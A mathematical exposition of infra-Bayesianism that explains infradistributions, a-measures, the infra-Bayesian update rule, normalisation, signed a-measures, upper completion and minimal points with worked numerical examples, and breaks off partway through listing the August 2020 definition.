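# Infradistributions: convex sets of a-measures and their dual expectation functionals

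## From one probability distribution to a worst case over many

An infradistribution generalises a probability distribution for a reasoner who cannot settle on one. A probability distribution gives every payoff function an expected value. An infradistribution gives it the lowest expected value across a whole set of possibilities, so the true expected value is at least that high if the truth lies in the set. According to the nLab entry *infra-Bayesianism*, infradistributions generalise credal sets (closed convex sets of probability distributions, long used in imprecise probability), which in turn generalise probability distributions. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy developed the theory from 2020 as the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism, their account of how an agent can learn and act in a world too complicated for it to model exactly.

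### A coin with an uncertain bias

Suppose a gambler knows that a coin's chance of heads, p, lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and knows nothing else about it. A bet f pays f(H) on heads and f(T) on tails. For any particular p its expected value is p·f(H) + (1 − p)·f(T), and its worst-case expectation is the smallest such value:

h(f) = min over p in [0.2, 0.6] of p·f(H) + (1 − p)·f(T)

The expected value of any bet is linear in p, so its minimum over the interval always occurs at an endpoint, and two calculations are enough to find it.

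| Bet (heads, tails) | Value if p = 0.2 | Value if p = 0.6 | Worst case h(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads bet (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Tails bet (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Half of each (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If h were linear, half of each bet would be worth the average of 0.2 and 0.4, which is 0.3. It is worth 0.5. The heads bet does worst at p = 0.2 and the tails bet at p = 0.6, and one coin cannot have both biases, so each bet covers the other's bad case. In general, for any bets f and g and any q between 0 and 1,

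h(q·f + (1 − q)·g) ≥ q·h(f) + (1 − q)·h(g)

and a function with this property is concave: its graph never dips below the straight line joining two of its points. To see the shape, take the bets that pay t on heads and 1 − t on tails. As t goes from 0 to 1, h climbs from 0.4 to 0.5 at the halfway point and then drops to 0.2. A known bias would give a straight line with no kink.

Linearity also fails when the gambler sells a bet instead of buying it. Selling the heads bet means holding the bet (−1, 0), whose worst-case expectation is −0.6. The gambler will therefore pay at most 0.2 for the heads bet and demand at least 0.6 to sell it, and will do neither at prices in between.

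### Knightian uncertainty, maximin and Murphy

The gambler could replace the interval with a single probability by averaging over it. If every p from 0.2 to 0.6 is equally likely, the overall chance of heads is 0.4, so the heads bet is worth 0.4, the tails bet is worth 0.6, and valuation is linear again. But the even weighting is an additional belief, and nothing the gambler knows supports it. Economists call this situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about "unmeasurable uncertainty" in 1921. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two approaches by whether a prior is available. An agent averages over the candidate distributions if it has reasonable grounds for weighting them; otherwise it keeps them separate and judges each action by the worst candidate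 for that action.

The matching decision rule, maximin, is to choose the action whose worst-case expectation is highest. A maximin gambler offered the heads bet, the tails bet or a certain 0.45 takes the 0.45. A gambler who averages takes the tails bet, for an expected 0.6. If half of each bet is also on offer, the maximin gambler takes that instead, because its worst-case expectation is 0.5.

The worst case can be pictured as an opponent who sees the bet and then chooses the p in the interval that minimizes the gambler's expected payoff. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's screen name) and Vanessa Kosoy, calls this opponent Murphy. Murphy is a device for stating guarantees and doesn't imply that the world is hostile. The actual expected payoff is at least h(f) as long as p lies in the interval, and it will usually be higher if nobody is working against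 the gambler.

Sometimes such an opponent really exists. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example with two yes-no questions, each with probability 1/2 of the answer yes. Omega, a powerful predictor, chooses which question to ask, and the player may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob holds a single probability distribution over the answers and Omega's choice, and assumes that his bet influences neither. Whichever question he is asked, either yes or no must then have probability at least 1/2, so he expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 from the better bet, and he plays. Omega, however, can foresee both the answers and Bob's bets. If the two answers are independent, Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and in every other case Omega can pick one he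 gets wrong. His real expectation is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475 a round. Ingrid holds the set of all the distributions Bob might have chosen. For every betting strategy, the set includes a distribution under which Omega picks questions to make that strategy lose, so the worst-case expectation of betting is negative. Declining is worth 0, so she declines. Gelb grants that Bob could avoid the loss too, but he would have to believe in an odd causal link between his bets and the facts.

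How cautious a maximin agent is depends heavily on which doubts it expresses as probabilities and which it leaves as sets. Commenters on the introduction by Diffractor and Vanessa tested the worry that maximin makes an agent plan around remote disasters, using the example of a meteor that might fall during a gambling game. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about the meteor plans as if it will fall, and spends its time saying goodbye. Suppose instead that the agent gives probability 0.95 to a hypothesis on which the game runs normally and 0.05 to one on which anything may happen. It then takes the worst-case expectation of a choice f under each hypothesis, h₁(f) and h₂(f), and weights them by probability, so f is worth 0.95·h₁(f) + 0.05·h₂(f). If the worst case under the second hypothesis is a meteor that kills the agent whatever it does, h₂ is the same for every choice and doesn't affect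 the comparison. For example, if one lever guarantees winnings of 0.8 in the normal game, another guarantees 0.5, and both yield nothing after a meteor strike, they score 0.76 and 0.475, and the agent still picks the better lever.

### Origin of the theory

Appel and Kosoy wanted beliefs of this kind to address a weakness in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian agent starts with a class of hypotheses and a prior over them. If the true environment has positive prior probability (a "grain of truth"), a classical theorem guarantees that the agent's predictions under its own policy converge to the truth. An agent in the real world cannot expect to meet that condition, because its environment contains the agent itself and perhaps other, more complex agents, and it cannot compute hypotheses more complex than it is. When the condition fails, learning can go badly wrong. Gelb considers a predictor that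 assumes a sequence of coin flips comes from a coin of fixed unknown bias, and so estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). The actual sequence is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After the 4 heads, the predictor estimates the chance of heads as 6/9, but the next 8 flips are tails. It then estimates the chance of tails as 11/17, but the next 16 flips are heads. At the end of each run, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that will not occur in the next run. Kosoy, interviewed on the podcast AXRP in March 2021, described the alternative as believing in properties of the world without believing in a full model of it. For example, the belief that every even-numbered bit is zero corresponds to the set of all probability distributions on bit sequences that make those bits zero with certainty. The agent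 can learn and exploit this regularity even if the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern that no computer could generate.

Appel and Kosoy published the work as a series of online posts after about five months of collaboration. Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel wrote the text and filled out the proofs. The forum index *infra bayesianism* dates the early technical posts to 27 August 2020. In a later note at the head of their introduction, Appel and Kosoy advise newcomers not to start with the sequence, because its notation is obsolete and it wasn't designed for teaching, though it contains some results available nowhere else. They recommend Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. Gelb keeps mostly to credal sets and goes beyond them only in the fifth part, so the older posts are still necessary for the general theory. Readers moving between the two must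 also reverse a sign, because Gelb's agents minimise their largest expected loss, while Appel and Kosoy's maximise their smallest expected payoff.

### Spaces, functions and measures

The outcomes that interest an agent may be whole histories of actions and observations, with infinitely many possibilities, so the theory needs a notion of distance between outcomes. A metric space is a set with a distance between its points, and it is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence converging to a point of the set. The interval [0, 1] is compact, but the real line is not, because no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, … converges. Infinite bit strings form a compact space if two strings count as close when they first differ at a late position.

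Compactness excludes the whole numbers and the real line, so Appel and Kosoy later moved to Polish spaces, which include both as well as every compact metric space. A space is Polish if it admits a distance under which every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space, and some countable list of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. The real line qualifies, with the fractions as the list. The fractions alone do not form a Polish space. Under the usual distance, they have gaps at numbers such as √2.

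A payoff function f assigns a number to each outcome. In this theory, f must be continuous, so that nearby outcomes have nearly the same payoff, and bounded, so that all payoffs lie between two fixed limits. On the real line, 1/(1 + x²) meets both conditions. The function x² is continuous but unbounded, and a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 is bounded but discontinuous. The distance between two payoff functions is the largest gap between their values at any outcome (strictly, the supremum of the gaps).

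A finite signed measure spreads a finite amount of mass, some of it possibly negative, over the outcomes. For example, it might put 0.7 on heads and −0.2 on tails. If none of the mass is negative, it is a measure, and if the total mass is also 1, it is a probability distribution. Integrating a payoff function f against a finite signed measure m gives a number m(f), which in the example is 0.7·f(H) − 0.2·f(T). A map from functions to numbers is called a functional, and this one is linear, meaning that m(a·f + c·g) = a·m(f) + c·m(g) for any numbers a and c. On a compact metric space, every continuous linear functional on the continuous functions comes from exactly one finite signed measure, so one may treat the measure and the functional as the same object. On the real line, some continuous linear functionals on the bounded continuous functions come from no measure at all, which is one reason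 the later definitions for Polish spaces include an extra compactness condition.

Measures mₙ converge weakly to m if mₙ(f) approaches m(f) for every bounded continuous f. For example, put probability 1 on the point 0.9, then on 0.99, then on 0.999, and so on. These point masses should approach the point mass at 1, and under weak convergence they do, because the expectations f(0.9), f(0.99), f(0.999), … approach f(1) when f is continuous. Convergence in total variation distance is stricter. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The event "exactly 1" has probability 0 under every member of the sequence and probability 1 under the weak limit, so the total variation distance stays at 1. On a finite set of outcomes, the two kinds of convergence agree.

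Weak convergence suits learning because a model can be useful without being right forever. An environment that emits only zeros and one that emits a million zeros and then only ones are at the maximum distance in total variation but very close in the weak sense. Weak convergence also makes the set of all probability distributions on a compact space compact, so Murphy has a worst choice for every continuous payoff. Without compactness, there may be no worst choice. For example, if the outcome can be any whole number n ≥ 1 and the payoff is 1/n, Murphy can push the expectation as close to 0 as he likes but never reach it. General definitions therefore use the infimum, the greatest lower bound, instead of the minimum.

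A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The biases in [0.2, 0.6] form a convex set. The union of [0, 0.25] and [0.75, 1] is not convex, because an even mixture of 0.25 and 0.75 is 0.5, which is in neither interval. Adding the missing mixtures to a set never changes a worst-case expectation, because the expected value of a mixture lies between the expected values of the distributions being mixed. Adding limit points, which makes the set closed, never changes it either. A closed convex cone is a closed set that contains every sum and every non-negative multiple of its members, such as the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are at least zero. The measures on a space form such a cone, but the probability distributions do not, because doubling one gives a total mass of 2.

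The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. The function 3x has Lipschitz constant 3, and √x on [0, 1] has none because its graph becomes arbitrarily steep near zero. The coin's h has Lipschitz constant 1, so changing each payoff by at most 0.1 changes the worst-case expectation by at most 0.1.

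### A set and a functional

The gambler's belief about the coin can be described as a set, the interval of biases from 0.2 to 0.6, or as a functional h that assigns each bet its worst-case value. Minimising expected value over the set gives h. The functional h also determines the set, because any admissible bias p must give every bet f an expected value of at least h(f). The heads bet requires p ≥ 0.2, and the tails bet requires 1 − p ≥ 0.4, or p ≤ 0.6. These two bets are enough to recover the interval.

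An infradistribution in general has the same two forms. One is a closed convex set of pairs (m, b), where m is a measure and b is a guaranteed payoff. Including b lets a belief retain what is at stake in outcomes that an observation has ruled out. The other form is a functional h on bounded continuous functions, where h(f) is the infimum of m(f) + b over the set. This functional is concave and monotone, meaning that raising a payoff anywhere never lowers the value. Kosoy told AXRP that she finds the functional form more elegant, since a probability distribution is also a way to take expected values. Ordinary probability requires the expectation functional to be linear, and infradistributions relax this to concavity.

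## A-measures: a measure paired with a guaranteed payoff

Appel and Kosoy call the pairs that make up an infradistribution a-measures, short for affine measures. An a-measure is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure and the offset b is a number no smaller than 0. Writing m as λμ, where μ is a probability distribution and the scale λ ≥ 0 is the total mass, gives the equivalent form (λμ, b). The value of a payoff function f under an a-measure is

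m(f) + b = λ·μ(f) + b

where μ(f) is the ordinary expected value of f. For example, let m put masses 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 on three states, and let b = 0.3. Then λ = 0.5 and μ = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). A bet that pays 1 in state 1 and nothing elsewhere is worth 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and a bet that never pays anything is still worth 0.3. An ordinary probability distribution is an a-measure with λ = 1 and b = 0.

The a-measures on a space form a closed convex cone. On three states, an a-measure consists of four numbers (three masses and the offset b), and the cone is the region of four-dimensional space where none of them is negative. Signed a-measures form a larger cone and allow negative mass if b is at least as large as the total negative mass.

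The scale λ measures how much the bet matters. Raising the payoff by 0.1 in every state raises the value by 0.1λ. The offset b is the part of the value that doesn't depend on the bet. Aryal and colleagues describe λ as the weight on the distribution μ, and b as the value of the branches of history that an observation has eliminated. If a belief contained only one a-measure, neither number would affect any decision (unless λ were 0), because multiplying every bet's value by the same positive number and adding the same constant doesn't change their order. They matter when Murphy can choose among several a-measures. A large offset makes an a-measure less useful to him, since the agent collects b under it whatever happens. A large scale does the same for bets with positive payoffs.

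### What separate conditioning loses

Suppose an agent's belief consists of two distributions on three states, P = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and Q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), together with their mixtures. The agent then learns that state 3 did not occur. Full Bayesian updating conditions each distribution by Bayes' rule. P has 0.4 of its mass left, and dividing by 0.4 gives (0.25, 0.75) on states 1 and 2. Q has 0.8 left, and dividing by 0.8 gives (0.75, 0.25). Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, derives this rule from axioms about preferences. She defends it by arguing that a cautious agent would not reject a distribution without being sure that it is false.

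After separate conditioning, a bet that pays 1 in state 1 and a bet that pays 1 in state 2 both have a worst-case value of 0.25, so the agent is indifferent between them. When planning ahead, it would have preferred one of them, depending on the payoff in state 3. If state 3 pays 1 whichever bet the agent holds, the bet on state 1 has payoffs (1, 0, 1), which are worth 0.7 under P and 0.8 under Q. The bet on state 2 has payoffs (0, 1, 1), worth 0.9 under P and 0.4 under Q. The worst cases are 0.7 and 0.4, so the bet on state 1 is better. If state 3 pays nothing, the worst cases are 0.1 and 0.2, so the bet on state 2 is better.

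Conditioning each distribution separately discards two facts that these plans relied on. The first is that the observation was twice as likely under Q as under P. Dividing each distribution by its own remaining mass removes this information, but keeping the unnormalised measures (0.1, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2) would preserve it. The second is the expected payoff from state 3 under each distribution, which a measure alone cannot record.

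Diffractor and Vanessa show why the offset is needed with an example in which the retained masses are equal. An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the environment REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in, and it plans to say "tails" if the coin lands tails.

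Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this probability 1/2, and each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the two answers look equally good if the agent considers only what happens after heads. The agent's plan for tails had an expected contribution of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. With these added as offsets, saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 under COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent should say "tails", which it would also have chosen before the toss.

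### The raw update

The update has two steps. The first, the raw update, removes the mass outside the observed event E and moves the payoff expected there into the offset. Let g be the payoff function that the agent assigns to outcomes off the event. Then

(m, b) → (m restricted to E, b + expected payoff of g off E under m)

In the three-state example, E consists of states 1 and 2, so g only has to be defined on state 3. With g = 1, P becomes the measure (0.1, 0.3) with offset 0.6, and Q becomes (0.6, 0.2) with offset 0.2. With g = 0, the measures don't change and both offsets are 0.

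The raw update doesn't change the value of any plan. A bet f on states 1 and 2 is worth the same under the new a-measure as the combined payoff "f on E, g off E" was under the old one. For example, with g = 1, the bet on state 1 is worth 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 under P and 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 under Q, as before.

The raw update is also linear, so it sends an even mixture of P and Q to the even mixture of their images. Conditioning P and Q separately doesn't preserve mixtures in this way. Their even mixture is (0.35, 0.25, 0.4), which conditions to about (0.58, 0.42), whereas the even mixture of the two conditioned distributions is (0.5, 0.5). Because a linear update never creates new corner points in a belief, Aryal and colleagues could write a program that stores and updates only those points.

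### Normalisation

The second step puts the result back on a standard scale. A probability distribution gives the constant payoff 0 an expected value of 0, and the constant payoff 1 an expected value of 1. An infradistribution must satisfy the same two conditions, h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. An a-measure values the constant 0 at b and the constant 1 at λ + b, so the conditions become

h(0) = inf b = 0 and h(1) = inf (λ + b) = 1

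where each infimum runs over all the a-measures in the set. The first condition says that there is no positive payoff that every a-measure guarantees. The second says that λ + b is never below 1 and that 1 is its greatest lower bound. One a-measure may have the smallest b and a different one the smallest λ + b.

To normalise a set that fails these conditions, subtract h(0) from every offset and then divide everything by h(1) − h(0):

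(m, b) → ( m / (h(1) − h(0)), (b − h(0)) / (h(1) − h(0)) )

The smallest offset becomes 0 and the smallest λ + b becomes 1. Each worst-case value h(f) becomes (h(f) − h(0)) / (h(1) − h(0)), so the ranking of bets stays the same. Combining the two steps gives a formula for the updated functional directly in terms of the old one:

h(f given E, g) = [h(f on E, g off E) − h(0 on E, g off E)] / [h(1 on E, g off E) − h(0 on E, g off E)]

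With g = 1, the raw a-measures have offsets 0.6 and 0.2, and λ + b = 1 for both. Normalising therefore subtracts 0.2 from the offsets and then divides by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With g = 0, both offsets are already 0 and the smallest total mass is 0.4, so normalising only divides by 0.4.

| g | Starting from | After the raw update | After normalisation | λ + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | (0.1, 0.3), b = 0.6 | (0.125, 0.375), b = 0.5 | 1 |
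| 1 | Q | (0.6, 0.2), b = 0.2 | (0.75, 0.25), b = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | P | (0.1, 0.3), b = 0 | (0.25, 0.75), b = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Q | (0.6, 0.2), b = 0 | (1.5, 0.5), b = 0 | 2 |

With g = 1, the bet on state 1 is worth 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625 under the a-measure from P and 0.75 under the one from Q, so its worst-case value is 0.625. With g = 0, it is worth 0.25 and 1.5, so its worst-case value is 0.25. The bet on state 2 works the same way.

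| Bet | Separate conditioning | Update with g = 1 | Update with g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in state 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 1 in state 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Both updates restore the preferences the agent had when planning ahead. It prefers the bet on state 1 when g = 1 and the bet on state 2 when g = 0.

When g = 1, each a-measure in the example can be read as a lottery. Under the one from P, the agent has a 0.5 chance of playing the bet at odds (0.25, 0.75) and otherwise receives 1. The chance of receiving 1 makes P less useful to Murphy, so he mostly does better with Q, which gave the observation a higher probability. When g = 0, the a-measure from Q has total mass 2 because Q made the observation twice as likely as P did, and the masses are scaled so that P's remaining mass is 1. A mass of 2 can't be read as a probability. A bet with positive payoffs counts for twice as much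 under Q, so Murphy mostly does better with P. The resulting infradistribution is cohomogeneous for g = 1 and homogeneous for g = 0.

### Earlier rules with an off-event payoff

Economists had already tried fixing a payoff outside the observed event. As Pires recounts, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1993 that after observing E, an agent should rank two bets by its earlier preference between them, with both assigned the same payoff outside E. They favoured assigning the best available prize, which is g = 1 if payoffs run from 0 to 1. They considered this pessimistic because the agent behaves as if it has just missed the best possible outcome.

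Gilboa and Schmeidler connected the best-prize rule with maximum likelihood updating, which keeps only the distributions that gave the event the highest probability and conditions them on it. The two rules agree for beliefs that can be expressed as a single non-additive probability, but they can differ for other sets. In the three-state example, maximum likelihood updating keeps only Q and gives the bet on state 1 a value of 0.75. The update with g = 1 gives 0.625, because P remains in the set with its offset of 0.5.

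Full Bayesian updating can also be described with an off-event payoff that changes from bet to bet. By one of Pires's axioms, if an agent is indifferent between a bet and a sure amount y given E, then before the observation it must also be indifferent between y and a combined bet that pays the same as the original on E and pays y off E. Separate conditioning values the bet on state 1 at 0.25, so the combined payoffs are (1, 0, 0.25). These are worth 0.25 under P and 0.65 under Q, so the worst case is 0.25, as the axiom requires. An even split between the bets on states 1 and 2 has a conditional value of 0.5, so its payoff in state 3 must be 0.5. In the infra-Bayesian update, the off-event payoff g is the same for every bet, so the update preserves the ranking of plans that share that g.

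### Recovering Bayes' rule

If the belief is a single probability distribution μ, the choice of g makes no difference and the update reduces to Bayes' rule. The raw update produces one a-measure, made up of μ restricted to E and an offset b equal to the expected payoff of g outside E. Because this is the only a-measure, h(0) equals its offset, and subtracting h(0) leaves b = 0. Dividing by h(1) − h(0), which equals μ(E), then gives μ conditioned on E.

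For example, the raw update of P alone gives (0.1, 0.3) with offset 0.6g. Subtracting 0.6g and dividing by 0.4 gives (0.25, 0.75) for any g. With both P and Q, the offsets are 0.6g and 0.2g, so subtracting one constant can't remove both unless g = 0. Even if g = 0, the masses are 0.4 and 0.8, and dividing by one constant can't bring both to 1.

Aryal and colleagues used this special case to check their program. They gave an ordinary Bayesian agent and an infra-Bayesian agent the same grid of hypotheses about a two-armed bandit (a choice between two levers with unknown chances of paying out), with the same uniform prior. The infra-Bayesian agent held its whole prior as one a-measure, so Murphy had no choice to make. In four environments with matched random seeds, the two agents had identical regret and action probabilities. This confirms that the program handles the special case correctly,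 but it doesn't test what happens when Murphy can choose among several a-measures.

### When normalisation fails

The normalisation formula divides by zero when h(1) = h(0). Suppose both equal β, and some a-measure attains the minimum value of λ + b. No offset is below β, so this a-measure must have λ = 0 and b = β, and it gives β whatever the agent bets. Every other a-measure gives at least β when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For such payoffs, (0, β) is therefore the only minimal point, meaning the only a-measure needed to determine worst-case values, and the agent cannot improve its worst case. In ordinary probability, the same division by zero occurs when conditioning on an event of probability 0.

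How easily this happens depends on g. If the original belief is a set of probability distributions, h(1) − h(0) after the raw update is the lowest probability any of them gives the event when g = 0, and the highest when g = 1. Suppose the belief contains P and R = (0, 0, 1), and that state 3 again did not occur. With g = 0, R becomes (0, 0) with offset 0, so normalisation fails even though P gave the event probability 0.4. With g = 1, R becomes (0, 0) with offset 1, and P becomes (0.1, 0.3) with offset 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 from the offsets and dividing by 0.4 turns P into (0.25, 0.75) with b = 0 and leaves R with no mass and b = 1. Every bet now has value 1 under R, so R no longer affects the worst-case value of bets that pay at most 1.

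*Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009) describes the usual convention for separate conditioning, which is to discard every distribution that gives the observed event probability 0 and condition the rest. This leaves no distributions only if every one of them gives the event probability 0. The update with g = 1 fails under the same condition, but the update with g = 0 fails if even one distribution gives the event probability 0.

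### Repeated and uncertain observations

The update rule adds to b instead of replacing it because an agent that keeps observing starts each update with offsets left over from earlier updates. Suppose the agent updates with g = 1 on learning that state 3 did not occur, and then learns that state 2 did not occur either. In the second update, the a-measure from P goes from (0.125, 0.375) with offset 0.5 to a mass of 0.125 on state 1 with offset 0.875. The a-measure from Q goes from (0.75, 0.25) with offset 0 to a mass of 0.75 on state 1 with offset 0.25. Normalising subtracts 0.25 from both offsets, then divides the masses and offsets by 0.75. This leaves P with mass 1/6 and offset 5/6, and Q with mass 1 and offset 0. Updating the original P and Q once, on learning that state 1 occurred, gives the same result. In general, if g stays the same and normalisation succeeds, updating on two events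 in turn is equivalent to updating once on their intersection.

On a continuous space, a payoff that equals f on an event and g off it will usually jump at the boundary, and h is defined only for continuous payoffs. The problem doesn't arise for an event that is both open and closed, such as all infinite histories that begin with a given finite sequence of actions and observations. For other observations, one can replace the event with a continuous likelihood function L, where L(x) is the probability of making the observation if the outcome is x. The combined payoff becomes L·f + (1 − L)·g, and the raw update becomes

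(m, b) → (L·m, b + m((1 − L)·g))

where L·m is the measure m with its mass at each outcome x multiplied by L(x). This amounts to forming a joint belief about the outcome and whether the agent makes the observation, and then updating on the observation having been made.

Suppose the agent's sensor always reports "not state 3" in states 1 and 2, and does so half the time in state 3. After this report, with g = 1, P becomes (0.1, 0.3, 0.3) with offset 0.3, and Q becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.1) with offset 0.1. Normalising subtracts 0.1 from each offset, then divides the measures and offsets by 0.9. The bet on state 1 is then worth (0.1 + 0.2)/0.9, or about 0.33, under P and about 0.67 under Q. Its worst-case value is about 0.33, compared with 0.1 before the report and 0.625 when the agent knows that state 3 did not occur.

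## Upper completion, signed a-measures and the two definitions of an infradistribution

Different sets of a-measures can give every payoff function the same worst-case value. For the coin with a bias between 0.2 and 0.6, for example, the two endpoints give every bet the same worst-case value as the whole interval. No decision could depend on which of these sets the gambler held, so treating them as rival hypotheses would be pointless. Appel and Kosoy wanted any two distinct infradistributions to assign different values to at least one payoff function. They therefore represented all the sets that share the same worst-case values by the largest one, which contains every pair (m, b) that can be added without changing any of those values.

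The payoffs that the agent may face determine which pairs these are. In the original definition, from August 2020, payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the outcomes form a compact metric space. The later definition allows every bounded continuous payoff function on a Polish space.

### Pairs that make no difference

As with sets of probability distributions, adding limit points and mixtures to a set B of pairs (m, b) never changes a worst-case value, because m(f) + b is continuous and linear in (m, b). Adding both makes B closed and convex.

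Upper completion then adds pairs that Murphy never has a reason to choose. Let (m, b) belong to B, and let (m′, b′) be a pair with m′(f) + b′ ≥ 0 for every allowed payoff function f. The value of their sum is

(m + m′)(f) + (b + b′) = [m(f) + b] + [m′(f) + b′] ≥ m(f) + b

so Murphy does at least as well with the original pair, whatever the bet. If payoffs are never negative, (m′, b′) can be any a-measure, because extra mass and extra offset can only raise the value. If payoffs also never exceed 1, some pairs with negative mass qualify too.

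### Signed a-measures

A signed a-measure, or sa-measure, is a pair (m, b) where m is a signed measure and b is at least as large as the total negative mass of m. On two states, ((−0.5, 0.2), 0.5) is an sa-measure, but ((−0.5, 0.2), 0.4) is not.

The sa-measures are exactly the pairs (m, b) with m(f) + b ≥ 0 for every continuous payoff function f with values in [0, 1]. Let N be the total negative mass of m. The negative mass contributes at least −N to m(f) and the positive mass at least 0, so m(f) + b ≥ b − N, which is non-negative if b ≥ N. Conversely, suppose b < N. The function that is 1 where m is negative and 0 elsewhere gives the negative value b − N. This function is usually discontinuous, but continuous functions with values in [0, 1] can give values as close to b − N as we like, so some of them also give a negative value.

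Suppose B contains the a-measure ((1, 0), 0), which represents certainty that state 1 will occur. Adding the sa-measure above gives

((1, 0), 0) + ((−0.5, 0.2), 0.5) = ((0.5, 0.2), 0.5)

The result is an a-measure, but adding an a-measure to ((1, 0), 0) could never produce it, because that can't reduce the mass on state 1. For payoffs f₁ and f₂ in the two states, the old pair is worth f₁ and the new one is worth 0.5f₁ + 0.2f₂ + 0.5. The new pair is better by

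0.5(1 − f₁) + 0.2f₂

which is never negative when both payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In effect, the agent gives up half of its mass on state 1 for a guaranteed 0.5, and it can't lose by this if state 1 pays at most 1. With the payoffs (2, 0), however, the old pair is worth 2 and the new one only 1.5. Adding the new pair would then lower the worst-case value.

A reader asked why the theory needed signed measures when it later requires the pairs that matter to be a-measures. Appel pointed to additions of this kind. Without sa-measures, upper completion would miss some a-measures that make no difference, so the completed set would not be the largest one.

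### Why the completed set is the largest

A pair is harmless if, for every payoff function, some member of B has a value at least as low as the pair's. Appel and Kosoy prove that if B is closed and convex, every harmless pair is the sum of a single member of B and an sa-measure. This isn't obvious, because different members of B might meet the condition for different payoff functions.

The proof uses positive functionals, which are continuous linear maps that send pairs (m, b) to real numbers and are never negative on an sa-measure. The positive functionals are exactly the maps of the form c·(m(f) + b), where f is a payoff function with values in [0, 1] and c ≥ 0.

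To see this, let φ be a positive functional and let c = φ(0, 1), its value on an offset of 1 with no mass. If c = 0, then φ is zero everywhere. For any measure m, the pair (−m, b) is an sa-measure when b is large enough, so φ(−m, b) = −φ(m, 0) can't be negative. But φ(m, 0) can't be negative either, so it is 0. If c is positive, let δₓ be a unit mass at the outcome x and define f(x) = φ(δₓ, 0)/c. Then f(x) ≥ 0 because (δₓ, 0) is an sa-measure, and f(x) ≤ 1 because (−δₓ, 1) is also an sa-measure, so c − φ(δₓ, 0) ≥ 0. The function f is continuous because unit masses at converging points converge weakly.

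Suppose that a pair M lies outside the upper completion of B. The upper completion of a closed convex set is closed and convex, so by the Hahn–Banach theorem there is a continuous linear map φ whose value at M is lower than its infimum over the completed set. This φ can't be negative on any sa-measure, because otherwise one could add ever larger multiples of that sa-measure to a member of B, stay inside the completed set and send φ towards minus infinity. So φ equals a positive multiple of m(f) + b for some payoff function f. For that f, M has a lower value than anything in B, so adding M would change the worst case. Upper completion therefore adds exactly the pairs that don't change the worst case for any payoff function.

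### Minimal points

A pair M in B is minimal if it can be written as a member of B plus an sa-measure only when that sa-measure is zero, so upper completion could not have added it. The upper completion of the single pair ((1, 0), 0) has that pair as its only minimal point. It also contains ((0.5, 0.2), 0.5), which isn't minimal.

Every member of a non-empty closed set B is a minimal point plus an sa-measure. To find a minimal point below a given pair (m, b) in B, we look at all the members of B that give (m, b) when some sa-measure is added to them. Their offsets are at most b, because sa-measures never have negative offsets, and a similar calculation bounds their masses. These members therefore form a compact set, so every chain of them has a lower bound in B. By Zorn's lemma, at least one of them has no other member of B below it.

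Every member of B is worth at least as much as some minimal point below it, so the minimal points alone determine every worst-case value. Upper completion leaves the minimal points of B unchanged, and completing only those points gives the same set as completing B.

The minimal points also identify a closed convex set up to upper completion. If two such sets A and B have different minimal points, some payoff function with values in [0, 1] has different worst-case values under them. If each set's minimal points all lay in the other's upper completion, the two completions would be equal, and A and B would have the same minimal points. So one set has a minimal point outside the other's upper completion, and the separating hyperplane again gives a payoff function whose worst-case values differ. Appel thought that these results were elementary and that someone in convex analysis had probably proved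 them in greater generality.

The condition that both sets be convex is necessary. The set containing only the biases 0.2 and 0.6 has the same worst-case values as the full interval between them, but different minimal points. Every bias in the interval is minimal, because changing one bias into another removes mass from heads or tails, and there is no offset to cover the loss. Murphy can always do at least as well with an endpoint as with a bias strictly between them, but a convex set that contains the endpoints must also contain their mixtures.

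### The definition of August 2020

Let X be a compact metric space, and let payoff functions be continuous with values in [0, 1]. An infradistribution in the original sense is a set H of sa-measures that meets seven conditions:

1. H is non-empty.
2. H is closed.
3. H is convex.
4. H is upper complete, so adding an sa-measure to a member of H always gives another member.
5. Every minimal point of H is an a-measure.
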